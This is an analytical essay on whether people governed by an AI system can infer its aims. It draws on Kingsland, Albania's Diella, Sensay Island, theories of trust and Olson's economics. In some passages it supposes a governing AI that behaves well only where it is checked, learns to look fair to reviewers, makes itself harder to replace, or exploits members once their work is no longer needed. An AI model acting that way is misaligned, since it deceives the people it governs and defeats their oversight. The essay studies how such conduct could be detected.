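# Whether people inside an AI-run community can judge the intentions of the system that governs them

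## Communities run by an AI system and what their members can see

An AI-run community is a group of people who live or work under binding decisions that an AI system makes or enforces. The AI system is the *governing system*, and the people are its *members*. The *operator* is the person or company that owns the system, configures it or can replace it. Members would want to know what the system is trying to do, but it is not obvious that they could find out.

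Tax offices have used computers to automate rule-bound work for decades, and between 1971 and 1973 the Chilean government built Project Cybersyn, a computer network to help officials manage the national economy. People wrote the rules for these systems and could read them. Today's chatbots run on language models, which learn their behaviour from training on large amounts of text and feedback. They can draft a law, compare bids or answer a complaint without anyone writing rules for the task, so reading the rules is no longer enough to tell what the system is for.

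### From advice to binding rule

An AI system's role in a community can range from advising to ruling, depending on whether its output takes effect without a person's assent and whether people can reverse it afterwards. At the low end, the system gives advice or drafts text, and a person with authority decides whether to adopt it. Further up, its decisions stand unless someone overturns them. At the top, nobody in the community can overturn them. Only the upper part of the scale is strictly government by AI, though systems lower down can come closer to it in practice than they do formally.

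Kingsland, a city of some 20,000 people in the US state of Georgia, is an example of the low end. For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), the reporter Steven Hsieh obtained the ChatGPT history of the city manager, Lee Spell, which covered 1,974 sessions between November 2023 and September 2026. In December 2025 Spell wanted building standards for data centres. He found regulations that another Georgia county had proposed and told ChatGPT to rewrite them for Kingsland, which it did in under a minute. Less than three months later the city council passed the ordinance 3-0. ChatGPT wrote most of the text, including the standards for water and noise and the rules for testing generators. Hsieh thinks some or most of the language in any recent Kingsland ordinance probably came from ChatGPT too.

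People kept every formal power here. Spell chose the task and the source text, and the council voted. But just before the vote, one council member praised the ordinance while admitting, "I don't know who put it together". Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Hsieh that she sees public employees use AI output without reading or reviewing it. Where that happens, human approval is a formality, and the system ranks higher on the scale than the city's charter would suggest.

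City managers can imagine going further. In *What If AI Systems Self-Operate Our Cities?*, Jieutsa (2026) presented scenarios to eleven of them in Quebec. The paper describes a drift towards "self-operating governance", in which officials supervise algorithmic systems rather than run them. Eleven interviews about hypothetical cases are fairly weak evidence of what cities will do.

Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI system an official title. Its system, Diella, began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's platform for online services. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced it as minister for public procurement. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) summarizes the promise that Diella would keep public tenders free of corruption by assessing each submission independently. If those assessments decided who won, Diella would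 have binding authority over a good deal of public money.

That had not happened a year later. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*, reported that Diella's role in tenders was unclear, that the project was still in development and that no person was legally responsible for it. An expert in ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) considered Diella a standard electronic service with a face.

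The news since then has mostly been about plans. Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new model for centralised procurement, in which AI will analyse risk and prepare documents. A second system, Gjoni, is to join Diella. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama also said that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand. Diella does demonstrably help citizens with paperwork. A video message in its name, reproduced in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, put the total at over 3 million interactions and more than 160,000 documents. As of November 2026, Diella is a public-services assistant with a cabinet title, and its procurement role is still in preparation.

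On paper, Sensay Island is at the top of the scale. Dan Thomson, the British founder of the chatbot company Sensay, says he acquired an island in the Philippine province of Palawan in 2025. He declared it a micronation (a self-proclaimed state that no government recognises) under a council of AI replicas of historical figures. Tech.eu's *Can algorithms rule better than humans?* (2025) listed Marcus Aurelius as president and Winston Churchill as prime minister. To Vima reports that there are 17 replicas and describes a "Human Override Assembly" of nine elected residents who could overturn the council's decisions.

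A year after the project's launch, McBride reported for CNN in *He declared a new country governed by AI* that the island had a population of one, a groundskeeper called Mike, so an assembly of nine residents could not yet meet. Thomson said that about 12,000 people had registered an interest in residency and that he planned to open the residency programme in 2027. He did not respond when CNN asked him to confirm the documents for his lease. Under the island's constitution, the replicas put forward their views, review one another's and vote, and people then have to carry out the result. Thomson expects people to do less of this as AI systems acquire bank cards and hire contractors themselves.

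No AI system yet fully runs a community of people. The nearest thing is probably a simulation, such as Emergence World, whose inhabitants are AI agents too. Predictions about how people would fare in such a community have to rest on partial cases, research on AI systems, and what people have learned about other institutions that hold more information than those under them.

In an invented example, an AI system governs a settlement of 200 members. It allocates housing, assigns work and spends the common budget. The company that owns the site is the system's operator, which means it configured the system and could replace it. The system publishes its decisions with short reasons and also hears the appeals against them. Members can talk to one another freely and can leave, though they would lose something by leaving.

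### Control, benevolence and whose aims are in question

*Control* is the ability to determine what members can do, for whatever purpose. The settlement's system has a lot of control because it can move a family to a worse flat or put someone on night shifts.

A system's *aim*, or *intention*, is what its choices are directed at across situations, including ones it has not yet met. Using the word does not imply that the system is conscious. A chess program aims at checkmate in this sense, because its moves tend toward checkmate whatever the opponent does. The definition includes new situations because systems with different aims could make identical choices for years. A system that aims at the members' good and one that aims at rent for the operator would both fill an empty flat quickly, and might differ only when, say, a sick member falls behind on payments.

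A *benevolent* system aims at the members' good and gives weight to their own view of it. Control is a capacity and benevolence an aim, so a system can have both, or either one alone. An anaesthetist has almost total control over a patient for an hour and, in nearly every case, wants the patient to wake up well. By the same token, a member who learns that the system can evict anybody has learned nothing about its benevolence, and proof of its benevolence would not reduce its power to evict. (Some political theorists object to unchecked power even in kind hands, under the name of domination, but that is a complaint about control.)

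Thomson's case for his island conflates a lack of greed with care for the people governed. He told CNN that the AI replicas would govern "without the personal gains and motivations" of politicians. Even if that is true, they might not care about the people they govern. Thomson also worries that the council might start acquiring weapons and attacking neighbouring islands, which is a concern about what it could do with the power he plans to give it.

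There is also the matter of whose aims members are trying to judge. At least three sets are in play:

- *The aims the system learned.* Training shapes what a model's choices tend towards, and nobody wrote the result down. If the settlement's system had its training from reviewers who scored its allocations for fairness, it might have learned to be fair, or to look fair to reviewers.
- *The aims its developer wrote down.* A developer can publish a document on how the model should behave. For members this is evidence about the learned aims, and it is only as good as the training that was supposed to instil them.
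- *The aims of the operator.* The operator's instructions direct the system towards particular ends, and the members may never see them.

In a small example from Kingsland, the city manager, Spell, once asked ChatGPT to reword an email so that it would not sound as though "we broke the law", as Transformer found in the transcripts. That aim came from Spell, the operator, regardless of what the developer, OpenAI, had trained the model to do or written about it.

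The worry about the operator is more serious in Albania. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that prosecutors accuse senior officials of the National Agency for the Information Society, which developed Diella, of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and no court had convicted anyone when 24 Orë's *OCCRP* summarised the underlying journalistic investigation. The accusations are not evidence that anyone tampered with Diella, but they show why a bidder would also have to trust the people who configure it, even if the model itself were sound.

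Alondra Nelson, a fellow at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, told CNN that Sensay Island is "deeply anti-democratic" from the start because a single company and a single founder set the terms. Thomson replied that residents will be able to nominate replacements for council members, with a vote to follow. Such a vote would not affect Thomson's power to reconfigure the replicas, and McBride does not report any limit on that power.

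Members see the combined result of all this. In the settlement they see a housing list, and if it looks strange, the cause could be a quirk the model learned or an instruction the company gave last week.

### What the system knows and members do not

Economists call it *information asymmetry* when one party knows relevant things that the other cannot check. In one form, *hidden aims*, members cannot tell what kind of system they are dealing with, like a buyer who cannot tell whether a used car is sound. In the other, *hidden actions*, members cannot see what the system does, like an employer who cannot watch an employee work. More monitoring helps with hidden actions, but a system could behave perfectly only because it is being watched, and its aims would stay hidden.

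The settlement's system sees a good deal that its members do not:

- every member's housing application, work record, debts and complaints, side by side
- the whole budget, including payments to the operator and its contractors
- the options it considered and never put to anyone
- the operator's instructions, and when they changed
- which of its decisions people check, and how often
- which members object, and which of them usually give up

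A member sees one flat, one roster, the published reasons and whatever the neighbours mention. Two problems seem to me the most troublesome. Even a member who reads every published decision learns nothing about the alternatives, and a system that can identify what members check can behave well there and differently elsewhere.

Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that under the Albanian plan, businesses will no longer gather documents for a bid, because Diella will manage a virtual file on each of them. This will save firms work, but the system will hold every competitor's file while a losing bidder knows only its own. Rama has promised manual checks to narrow this gap, and their value depends on how much of the process a losing bidder can see.

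Uncovering hidden actions from outside is slow even where the law supports the request. Hsieh filed more than 150 public records requests with more than 120 local governments for transcripts of chatbot sessions used in making laws. Some refused, citing legal privilege, and many were still searching when he published. A handful sent screenshots of a few sessions, and Kingsland was unusual in handing over everything.

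### Weighing a piece of evidence

Members who cannot observe an aim directly can still reason about it from what they do observe. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives the arithmetic. In its odds form it reads:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior odds* are how much more probable one explanation seems than another before the evidence comes in. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is under the first explanation than under the second.

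Suppose members of the settlement consider only two explanations, that the system is benevolent or that it serves the operator against them. They start at odds of 4 to 1 for benevolence, a probability of 80%. Then they learn that the system gave a repair contract to a firm the operator owns, although another firm had bid less. A benevolent system might do this occasionally, perhaps because the cheaper firm does poor work. Say the chance of such an award is 10% if the system is benevolent and 40% if it serves the operator. The likelihood ratio is 10/40, or 1/4, so the new odds are 4 × 1/4 = 1, a probability of 50%.

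The numbers are guesses, and members will disagree about them, but the odds form separates disagreement about the prior odds from disagreement about the likelihood ratio. A trusting member and a suspicious one can start from different prior odds, agree on the likelihood ratio, and change their odds by the same factor. Evidence that is equally probable under both explanations has a ratio of 1 and should not change either member's odds, even if it is pleasant.

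Information asymmetry complicates the calculation, because members have to weigh how likely they were to see the contract under each explanation. The calculation above assumed that they would learn of it under either system. Suppose instead that they rely on the system to publish its contracts, and that a benevolent system would publish them all while one serving the operator would conceal nine in ten awards of this kind. The chance of members seeing such an award is then 10% under benevolence and 4% under the other explanation. If they see one, the ratio is 2.5 in favour of benevolence, and the odds rise from 4:1 to 10:1. If no such contract ever appears, the ratio is 90/96, and the odds fall only from 4:1 to 3.75:1. On these numbers, a spotless record compiled by the system itself is very weak evidence about its intentions either way.

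## What trust in an institution requires, and whether an AI system can meet it

Members can work out a likelihood ratio only for a definite claim, and "we can trust the system" is too vague to be one. It might mean that the housing list will be accurate, that the system wishes the members well, or that it would lose something by treating them badly. A member could have excellent evidence that the list will be accurate and none that the system wishes the members well.

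Philosophers and social scientists have several accounts of what trust involves, most of them written with people or human institutions in mind. The members of the 200-person settlement would need to look for something different under each account.

### Trust, reliance and discretion

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), describes trust as reliance on another's good will. The person who trusts accepts that the other could do harm and expects that they won't. People often depend on one another's habits and fears without this kind of trust. Baier gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them. A shopper can rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, but she trusts him only if she also counts on him to want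 his customers unharmed.

A settlement member who expects a repair within a week because repairs have always taken a week is relying on the system. She trusts the system if she expects that it would still fix her heating when nobody was checking and it had nothing to gain. The repair log is good evidence that a repair will take a week, but very little evidence that the system would make it under those conditions.

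Baier treats trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with C, some good that A cares about. B needs some discretion in looking after C, even in simple cases. A child sent to post a letter, for example, may have to decide what to do with it. Baier recalls that in Washington on Inauguration Day the mailboxes were sealed, so the parent was trusting the child to bring the letter home and not leave it on the ledge. In the settlement, a rule such as "allocate flats by waiting time" does not cover a family whose flat has just flooded, so somebody or something has to decide what to do for them.

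One way to betray trust is to do more than you were trusted to do. Baier's babysitter decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. A stranger in a library seizes a reader from behind, harmlessly, to teach her to be more careful. Both may mean well, but both have failed the people who trusted them. A system in the settlement would do the same if a member had trusted it only to find him a flat and it moved him away from the bar to protect his liver. Such a system is *paternalist*, meaning that it pursues what it thinks is good for members and overrides their own view.

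Discretion also makes bad intentions easier to hide. A surgeon or plumber who acts against a client's interests can pass off the result as an honest judgement that turned out badly, and so keep the client's trust and the chance to do more harm. Baier concludes that trusting someone with discretion includes trusting them not to mislead us about how they used it. This is a lot to ask of the settlement's members, who see only the published reasons.

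People in an AI-run community are also much weaker than the system that governs them. Baier thinks philosophers neglected trust partly because they pictured agreements between equals, whereas an infant's trust in its parents involves no agreement and very little equality. She thinks the best ground for confidence in such a case is that both sides share the good at stake. For example, a parent who loves a child loses something when the child is harmed.

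She also proposes testing whether a trust relationship is morally decent by asking whether it would survive each side knowing what the other relies on. Her example is a husband who counts on his wife's fear of his anger to keep her dutiful. Once the wife realises this, she has a reason to use whatever discretion she has to escape the threat. If the settlement's members count on the system's need to avoid replacement, the system would have a similar reason to make itself harder to replace. If the arrangement works only because members never read the accounts, telling them so would probably end it.

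Baier had doubts about the test. It covers only two parties at a time and leaves out their other relationships. Applying it can also damage trust, which she calls "a fragile plant, which may not endure inspection of its roots", even when those roots are healthy. That seems a good reason not to interrogate one's friends, but it is a much weaker reason where a system can evict people, because misplaced trust would harm the members more than losing some confidence would.

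### When the system no longer needs the members

Baier based trust on good will, but the political scientist Russell Hardin based it on interest. His book *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), in a passage quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, describes trust as "encapsulated interest". I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue, which gives you your own reason to take my interests into account. This account is attractive for members because they would need to know what the system stands to lose but would not need to see inside it.

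In Hardin's account, not every prediction about someone's interests counts as trust. Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, cites Hardin's example of a person who holds a gun to another's head. Trust is irrelevant there because the gunman knows the victim has an overwhelming interest in obeying, and so is almost certain to obey.

Suppose that in its early years the settlement runs on its members' work and rent. Almost any aim the system could have would suffer if they left or stopped cooperating, so it has an interest in keeping them content. A standard model from the theory of repeated games shows how much depends on this. Let the members' cooperation be worth *v* a year to the system, measured by whatever it aims at, and let *δ* be the probability that the arrangement lasts from one year into the next. The system could instead exploit the members once, say by emptying the common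 fund, for an extra gain of *g*, after which they would never cooperate again. Treating them well serves its aim better as long as

g < δv / (1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the expected value of future cooperation. With *v* at 10 and *δ* at 0.9, it is 90, so a gain of 50 is not worth taking. If the operator then buys machines that do most of the members' work and *v* falls to 2, the right-hand side falls to 18. The same gain of 50 is now worth taking, although the system's aim and record have not changed. If *v* reaches zero, any gain is worth taking.

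A defender of Hardin could look for other interests to replace the members' labour. The system might want a good reputation with future residents, but that helps only if outsiders hear about bad treatment, and the system compiles the records. The operator might want the rent, much as a ruler might treat his subjects well for as long as he gains from their prosperity. But then the members would be trusting the operator rather than the system, and the operator's interests could change too.

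The remaining option is sanctions. *Trust and interests* (2007), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, argues that powerful people mostly have little interest in being trustworthy towards weaker ones unless something outside the relationship can punish them. Some may be noble enough to behave well anyway, but "you wouldn't want to count on it". If members could replace the system, they would have a sanction, provided that the system needs to stay in place to achieve its aim. But they would then be relying on a threat, and Baier's test gives a reason to expect the system to work against that threat.

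So automation doesn't refute Hardin's account, but the account now implies that the members have no ground for trust. If they still have one, it must be something other than the system's interest in the relationship. Critics of Hardin have made the same point about people. Someone who hands in a stranger's wallet in a foreign city has no relationship to protect, and moral character seems a better explanation. An aim at the members' good could play the same role in an AI system, and the system could keep that aim even if it no longer needed their work. Unfortunately, the aim is hidden, so members can't check it from the outside as they could check interests.

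The residents may be able to get some evidence before the machines arrive. The settlement probably already has members whose cooperation is of little use to the system, such as a retired widow who pays a token rent. On Hardin's account, she has never had much reason to trust it. If it treats her as well as it treats the electrician, that is some evidence that it is benevolent. The evidence is weaker if the electrician is her son, because the system may be treating her well to keep his cooperation.

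Hardin also doubted that citizens could trust their governments in his sense, since they rarely know enough about the interests of the people in office. Möllering (2013), in *Trust without knowledge?*, replied that trust in government may be overrated, but that calling it impossible or unnecessary goes too far. He also objected that confidence and distrust are not simple alternatives to trust. Hardin's doubt applies even to a settlement as small as this one, because two hundred people can know one another well and still know very little about the system that governs them.

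### Competence, care and evidence

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. It traces trust to three qualities that the trusting person perceives in the other party. *Ability* is competence in a particular domain. *Benevolence* is wanting to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit motive. *Integrity* is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable.

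A system can have some of these qualities without the others. The settlement's system could schedule shifts very well and follow its published points rule exactly while caring nothing for anyone. It would have ability, and integrity too if members accept the rule, but not benevolence. A benevolent system might bend the rule for a member who lost points by being ill, though this would somewhat weaken its reputation for consistency. Members should expect to learn about ability first, because they can see within a month whether the roster is good, and they should be wary of inferring the other qualities from it.

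Members' own reports of how much they trust the system would be weak evidence about it, though asking them is a natural way to measure trust because the model concerns perceptions. In four experiments reported in Time, people with less power placed more trust in others than people with more power did. Weaker negotiators rated their partners as more trustworthy, and weaker players in an investment game handed over more money. If dependence itself produces trust, members are likely to trust the system whether it is benevolent or self-serving, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

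*Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's 2002 BBC lectures, begins with Confucius telling a disciple that a ruler who cannot keep weapons, food and trust should give up the weapons first, then the food, and hold on to trust to the end. O'Neill argues that people should place trust where they have evidence of trustworthiness, rather than simply trust more, and that they get this evidence by asking questions and seeing whether the answers hold up. Large quantities of published information do not help people who cannot assess it. In the settlement, a monthly file of decisions with short reasons is information of this sort. A member is better placed to judge the system if she can ask why she dropped two places on the housing list and compare the answer with what the neighbour who moved up was told.

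Members can take different attitudes to different decisions the system makes. Dunn, in *Trust and Political Agency*, distinguishes trust as a feeling from trust as a policy for dealing with other agents when we cannot be sure how they will use their freedom. People can choose only the policy at will. An uneasy member could sensibly accept the weekly roster without comment but insist on seeing the file behind every eviction.

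### The part of the system that members meet

Few people who trust a bank know how it works or who runs it. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann used the term *system trust* for confidence that a system works, even when people don't know anyone in it. In his view, trust lets people act without first thinking through everything that might go wrong. Anthony Giddens added in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990) that people still form their attitude to such systems at *access points*, where they meet the systems' representatives. For example, airline passengers cannot inspect the engines, so they take some reassurance from the cabin crew's calm.

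*AI and Trust* (2023), by the computer security writer Bruce Schneier, draws a similar distinction. Interpersonal trust concerns a person's intentions, while *social trust* concerns reliable and predictable behaviour, which laws and security technologies produce among strangers. Schneier says he trusts the airline to put trained and rested pilots in its cockpits more than he trusts the particular pilot. He expects people to confuse the two kinds of trust with AI, because it is a service that talks like a friend. He calls many existing online services "double agents" because they appear to work for their users while also working for the companies that own them. He argues that the gap between how AI appears and how it works inside is wider than with anything before it.

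The settlement's access point is the chat window where members make their appeals. A human housing clerk is also an access point, but she has her own conscience and might let slip that a rule is unfair, or look embarrassed while applying it. The governing system can easily produce sympathetic sentences, so a kind reply is about as probable from a *captured* system, which serves the operator or another party against the members, as from a benevolent one. To learn anything at the access point, members would have to find out whether it is connected to the system's actual decisions. If appeals changed outcomes, including in ways that cost the operator money, that would be fairly good evidence of a connection.

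Schneier also points out that people sometimes have no choice but to entrust themselves to the powerful, as they do with the only police force in town. Members of an AI-run community who have nowhere else to live must entrust themselves to the system whatever they think of it, so the fact that they live there does not show that they trust it.

### Following a system without trusting it

Members might decide that they need only good directions. Under Joseph Raz's *service conception* of authority, set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), an authority is normally legitimate for a person if they would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by working things out for themselves. The directives should rest on those same reasons. Once issued, they replace the person's own weighing of the reasons rather than adding one more reason to weigh.

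In a dry summer, every member of the settlement has reason not to empty the shared tank, but nobody knows how much the others are using. The system reads all the meters and can set a quota for each household. On Raz's account, the system has authority over water if members preserve it better by keeping to the quotas than by guessing. The system's motives are irrelevant to this test, so a self-serving system would meet it if its quotas were accurate, and a system that cared about the members would still fail if it couldn't calculate them correctly.

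This is a much easier question to answer than Baier's, because members can compare results. They have to do so one domain at a time, since a system that is good with water may be hopeless at deciding who should share a flat. Raz also held that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly, and whom to marry is probably one of them. (Someone who objects to domination has a further complaint that good results do not answer.)

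Members should worry most about the part of Raz's view that has the authority's judgement replace their own. A member who stops weighing the reasons also stops making the comparison she would need to notice that the service had got worse. Members can check last summer's quotas without knowing anything about the system's aim, but to expect good quotas next summer, when the operator may want the water for a hotel, they also need some view of what the system would do then.

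### Whether an AI system is a thing one can trust

Some philosophers think that people cannot trust AI systems at all. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) objects to a European Commission expert group's 2019 statement that people should establish a relationship of trust with AI. Ryan considers three accounts of trust. The affective account requires the trusted party to have suitable feelings or motives, and the normative account requires that they can be held responsible. AI systems fail both of these accounts but meet the requirements of the third, the rational account, which Ryan argues describes reliance and not trust. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* likewise concludes that doctors and patients can rely on clinical AI systems but cannot trust them.

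According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, to trust others we must be vulnerable to betrayal by them and rely on their competence and willingness. Few people doubt that AI systems can be competent. The dispute is about whether anything in them counts as willingness, and whether it makes sense to say that they betray us.

Alon Jacovi and colleagues, in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), require neither. They describe trust in a model as an expectation that it will keep to a particular "contract", such as treating similar applications alike. The trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that a less trustworthy model would be trusted less. The settlement's members can therefore ask whether their trust would fall if the allocations became unfair. It would not if it rests on the pleasant manner of the appeals chat. Ryan could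 accept all of this and call it well-founded reliance rather than trust.

C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), disputes that trust always concerns good will. One kind of trust, he argues, is relying on something without still asking whether it is reliable. A climber trusts her rope this way, and people trust the ground until an earthquake. A community member who has stopped wondering whether the housing list is right trusts the system in this sense, whatever motives it may have. The practical questions are when it is safe for her to stop asking and whether anything would prompt her to start again.

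In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose that some AI systems are a fourth kind of actor in society, next to people, the state and enterprises. Their claim concerns what the systems do and does not depend on consciousness. If they are right, trusting a governing system is like trusting a company or a state, and Baier explicitly allowed for trust in such artificial persons. But companies and states contain people, who can have good will or feel ashamed. The case for treating AI systems as actors rests on the power they exercise, and a system can have power without good will.

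Schneier, by contrast, holds that AI systems have no agency, that a human is always responsible for what they do, and that society needs their controllers to be trustworthy. He adds that this may change.

Members can probably gather evidence about the system without settling the dispute. A system's aim plays much of the role that good will plays in Baier's account. It distinguishes a system that would fix the heating unobserved from one that would not, and a system can have an aim without having feelings. Someone on Ryan's side could say that members are only relying on the system's aim, but members would still need to find out what that aim is.

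The sceptics have a stronger case on responsibility. *In AI We Trust* warns that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. If the settlement's system wrongly evicts a family, blaming the model does not help them. A named person at the operator has to be able to reverse the eviction and pay for the family's hotel stay.

### Trust that rests on correction

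Another view holds that both sides are mistaken about what makes trust possible. People cannot see into each other's minds either, but on this view they can trust one another because groups notice when someone breaks a norm and push back through gossip, anger, lost standing and punishment, often without anyone organising it. A member can leave tools in the common shed without studying her neighbours' characters, because a thief in a settlement of 200 would face these reactions.

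Experiments give this some support. In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had groups play an investment game in which no one met the same partner twice. Players still paid from their own earnings to fine those who contributed little. Contributions rose when fines were available and declined when they were not.

An AI system that governs a community largely lacks the unease that drives people to correct their mistakes. It has no friends to lose and presumably feels no distress after a bad decision. One strong view is that it therefore cannot deserve the kind of trust people give each other, because this unease is mostly unwritten and training cannot instill it. That view is speculative and may ask for too much. Courts and auditors restrain officials who feel no shame. The important thing seems to be that someone detects a bad decision and has the power to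 undo it, which does not require the system to suffer.

On the weaker version, members have to assess their own ability to oversee the system, rather than the system itself. They need to know whether they would notice if it broke the rules they accept, and whether the decision would then change. Both are in doubt in the settlement, where the system holds most of the records and also hears the appeals. Members could test this by agreeing on an obvious mistake in the roster, objecting to it together, and seeing how long it takes to disappear and whether it comes back.

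The accounts lead to the following questions for the settlement's members.

| Account | Question for members | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Good will | Would it look after what we entrusted to it, and only that, if nobody checked? | Its conduct where it did not expect a check; whether it stays within what members handed over |
| Encapsulated interest | What does it lose if we leave or stop cooperating? | Who does the work and pays the rent; its treatment of members it does not need |
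| Ability, benevolence and integrity | Is it competent, does it care, and does it keep to rules we accept? | Separate records for each quality, including cases where care and the rules conflict |
| Well-placed trust | Can we question it and check the answers? | Answers that members can compare with each other's files |
| Trust through access points | Does the part we meet affect the part we don't? | Appeals that change outcomes, including some at the operator's expense |
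| Service conception | Do we do better by our own reasons when we follow it? | Results with and without its directives, in each domain |
| Warranted trust in a contract | Would our trust fall if it got worse? | Whether members' trust drops after bad decisions |
| Unquestioning attitude | When can we stop asking, and what would make us start again? | How soon members noticed past errors |
| Correction by the group | Would we notice a departure and get it reversed? | Joint objections, and how long the reversals last |

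## Listing the aims that would explain the system's conduct

To work out a likelihood ratio, members first need a list of rival aims that might explain the system's conduct. They should write the list before looking at the evidence, because afterwards people can fit almost any decision to almost any aim.

Suppose the settlement's system closes the members' workshop and gives low use as the reason. A member who distrusts the operator thinks the company wants the space. Her neighbour, who likes the system, remembers the paint fumes and thinks it was protecting people's lungs. Both explanations fit the closure, so neither member has learned much. If they had estimated beforehand how likely such a closure would be under each explanation, they could not have adjusted the estimates to suit the outcome.

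Leaving an explanation off the list can do as much damage as guessing badly. Suppose the members put the chance of such a closure at 5% if the system is benevolent, 10% if it is self-serving, 40% if it is captured, 30% if it is paternalist and 20% if it means well but is incompetent. After the closure, a member who considered only benevolence and capture, and at first thought them equally probable, would put the probability of capture at 40/45, or 89%. A member who started with all five equally probable would put it at 40/105, or 38%, with paternalism close behind at 29%. Much of the first member's confidence came from leaving out the other three explanations. Even five may be too few, so it is sensible to reserve some probability for "something else".

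### The five explanations

A *benevolent* system should spend resources on members even when it gets nothing back, and should accept it when they refuse its help. It will still regularly disappoint people, because some flats are worse than others and someone has to live in them. A decision that is bad for one member is therefore weak evidence against benevolence unless the members can see the alternatives.

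A *self-serving* system treats members well only when doing so serves another aim of its own. That aim could be almost anything, such as enlarging the settlement, staying in operation or scoring well on a measure that its training rewarded. Members should expect decent treatment while they are useful to that aim. The system should act differently from a benevolent one when members stop being useful, or when helping them would hinder its aim more than advance it.

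A *captured* system, whether it serves the operator or somebody else, could make good decisions most of the time, because the party it serves would have no stake in who gets which laundry slot. Its bad decisions should favor that party's interests in contracts, rents and the use of land. Members could distinguish capture by the operator from self-service by watching whether decisions change when the company is sold. A system that serves whoever operates it would start to favor the new owner, while a self-serving system would have no reason to change unless the new owner affected its own aim.

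A *paternalist* system would build the same clinic and mend the same stairs as a benevolent one. The two would behave differently only when a member disagrees with the system about her own life. Someone who shares a paternalist system's views on diet, sleep and exercise might live under it for years without noticing that it is paternalist.

A *well-meaning but incompetent* system has the same aim as a benevolent one but lacks the knowledge or skill to carry it out. Its harm would be expected to benefit nobody in particular and to stop once someone supplies the missing fact. A family without heating in January is as badly off under this explanation as under the others, even though members may see it as the charitable one. The distinction matters mainly because the remedy is different, since better information could correct incompetence but would only make a captured system more effective.

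Different explanations could also fit the system's conduct in different areas. It might be benevolent on housing but captured on contracts, so members may need to apply the list to each area separately.

### Why a selfish ruler builds roads

A ruler with no concern for his subjects may still provide good public works, so the works don't prove good intentions. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). One of his examples was Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory and used his army to suppress bandits. Most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits, although he was taking their money too. Olson called such a ruler a "stationary bandit". People have little reason to produce anything if a roving bandit will take it all and leave. A bandit who stays and takes only part of what they produce gets more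 in the long run if they produce more, so he gains from public works that help them do so. Olson calls this an *encompassing interest* in the territory, and compares the ruler to a rancher who protects his cattle and gives them water.

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, developed the theory with formal proofs. In a simplified version, a ruler spends an amount *G* on public goods such as roads, and members' total output is *Y(G)*, which rises with *G*, but more slowly the more the ruler has already spent. The ruler takes a share *t* of output and pays for the roads out of it. A self-serving ruler wants the largest possible *tY(G) − G*, so he spends until

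t × Y′(G) = 1

where *Y′(G)* is the extra output from one more unit of spending. A benevolent ruler wants the largest possible *Y(G) − G*, the output that remains after paying for the roads, and so spends until

Y′(G) = 1

Suppose output is *Y* = 20√*G*, where *G* is spending on roads, and the self-serving ruler takes a share *t* = 0.5 of output. Each extra unit of spending adds about 10/√*G* to output. The self-serving ruler gets half of that gain, so he stops when 5/√*G* = 1, at a spending of 25. Output is then 100, of which he takes 50, spends 25 on roads and keeps 25, leaving members 50. The benevolent ruler counts the whole gain and stops when 10/√*G* = 1, at a spending of 100. Output is then 200 and the roads cost 100, leaving members 100.

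Both rulers build roads and, with these numbers, take half of what members produce, so a member could not tell them apart by the existence of roads or by her tax bill. The accounts would show a difference, because the benevolent ruler spends everything he collects on roads and the self-serving one spends half. She could also look at which roads were not built. The self-serving ruler stops when one more unit of spending would raise output by 2, because he would receive only 1 of it. In general, a self-serving ruler who takes a share *t* of output stops when the last unit raises output by 1/*t*. Olson's example is an autocrat who receives a third of any increase in income and spends until the last unit raises income by three. Projects that would return more than their cost but less than 1/*t* times their cost are therefore a good place to look for a difference between the rulers.

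The simplified model takes *t* as given. Olson's ruler also chooses *t*, raising taxes until a further rise would shrink output so much that he collected less. For an AI system, *t* can stand for the share of the members' output that helps the system's aim, whatever that is. If machines take over the work that the aim depends on, *t* falls.

| Ruler's share, *t* | Self-serving ruler spends | Output | Members keep |
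|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 6.25 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 20 | 18 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

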